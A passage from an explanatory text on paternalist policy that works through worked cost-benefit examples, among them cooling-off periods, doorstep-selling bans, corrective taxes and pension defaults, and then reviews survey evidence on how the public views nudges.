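One of their examples is a cooling-off period, which lets people cancel a purchase within a few days. Suppose 10 percent of those who buy a vacuum cleaner at the door regret it by the next morning, and each would gain $200 by cancelling. The other 90 percent lose $1 worth of time reading the notice. The rule costs $2 a sale to run, and sellers lose $10 a sale in profit. The total is

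0.1 × $200 − 0.9 × $1 − $2 − $10 = $7.10

so the rule is worth having. Now suppose the government bans doorstep selling instead, and each satisfied buyer loses $50. Even if the other costs stayed the same, the total would be −$37.

The planner also needs to know less to justify the cooling-off period. With these costs, it does more good than harm if more than about 6.5 percent of buyers regret their purchase, while the ban does so only if more than about 25 percent do. If 60 percent regretted it, the ban would produce a net gain of $88 a sale, but the other 40 percent of buyers would still lose $50 each. Conly could accept that, but asymmetric paternalism rules out the ban because the cost to people who made no mistake must be small, as well as outweighed by the benefit to those who did.

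Many corrective taxes also help some people while harming others. The $5 cigarette tax harms Ben half as much as it helps Anna. A pension default does better because employees who don't want the pension can easily opt out, but it still harms a man with an expensive overdraft who keeps putting off opting out.

A compulsory course is hard to justify because it costs $260 a student, including the value of ten hours of the student's time, even for those who already judge risks well. If a quarter of students make costly mistakes, the course has to save each of them $1,040 to break even, and the rest still lose $260 each. A voluntary course largely avoids these losses, but it also misses people who don't realise they need it.

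### What the public accepts

Surveys suggest that most people don't object to nudges in general. In a survey of 563 Americans that Sunstein published in 2016, 87 percent supported calorie labels in chain restaurants, 74 percent supported graphic warnings on cigarettes, and 71 percent supported requiring large employers to enrol staff in a pension unless the staff opt out. Only 41 percent supported subliminal advertisements in cinemas against smoking and overeating. In 2013, Stephanie Diepeveen and colleagues reviewed 200 studies of attitudes to public health policies and found more support for less intrusive policies, such as providing information, than for raising prices or restricting sales.

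Many people also say they prefer education to nudges. In another of Sunstein's surveys, most Americans who compared the two favoured financial education at work over automatic enrolment in a pension. Some, but not all, changed their minds when told to assume that enrolment worked much better. Shai Davidai and Eldar Shafir found that this preference shrinks when people judge each policy on its own, which is how voters usually encounter policies.

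People's views on whether nudging is acceptable also seem to depend on their politics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum in which people on the left supported a nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed the same nudge when it served a conservative one. People on the right did the opposite. People who complain that a nudge is manipulative may therefore often be objecting to the policy's aim.

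Mill thought the public was as likely to be wrong as right about conduct that doesn't affect it, so a majority's approval wouldn't have satisfied him. Diepeveen and colleagues found that people are more willing to restrict a habit they don't have, so the views of those who do have it matter more. When Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed smokers in four countries in 2002, about nine in ten said they wouldn't start smoking if they could live their lives again. That is some evidence that smokers would welcome help, although smokers who regret starting may still object to paying more for cigarettes.
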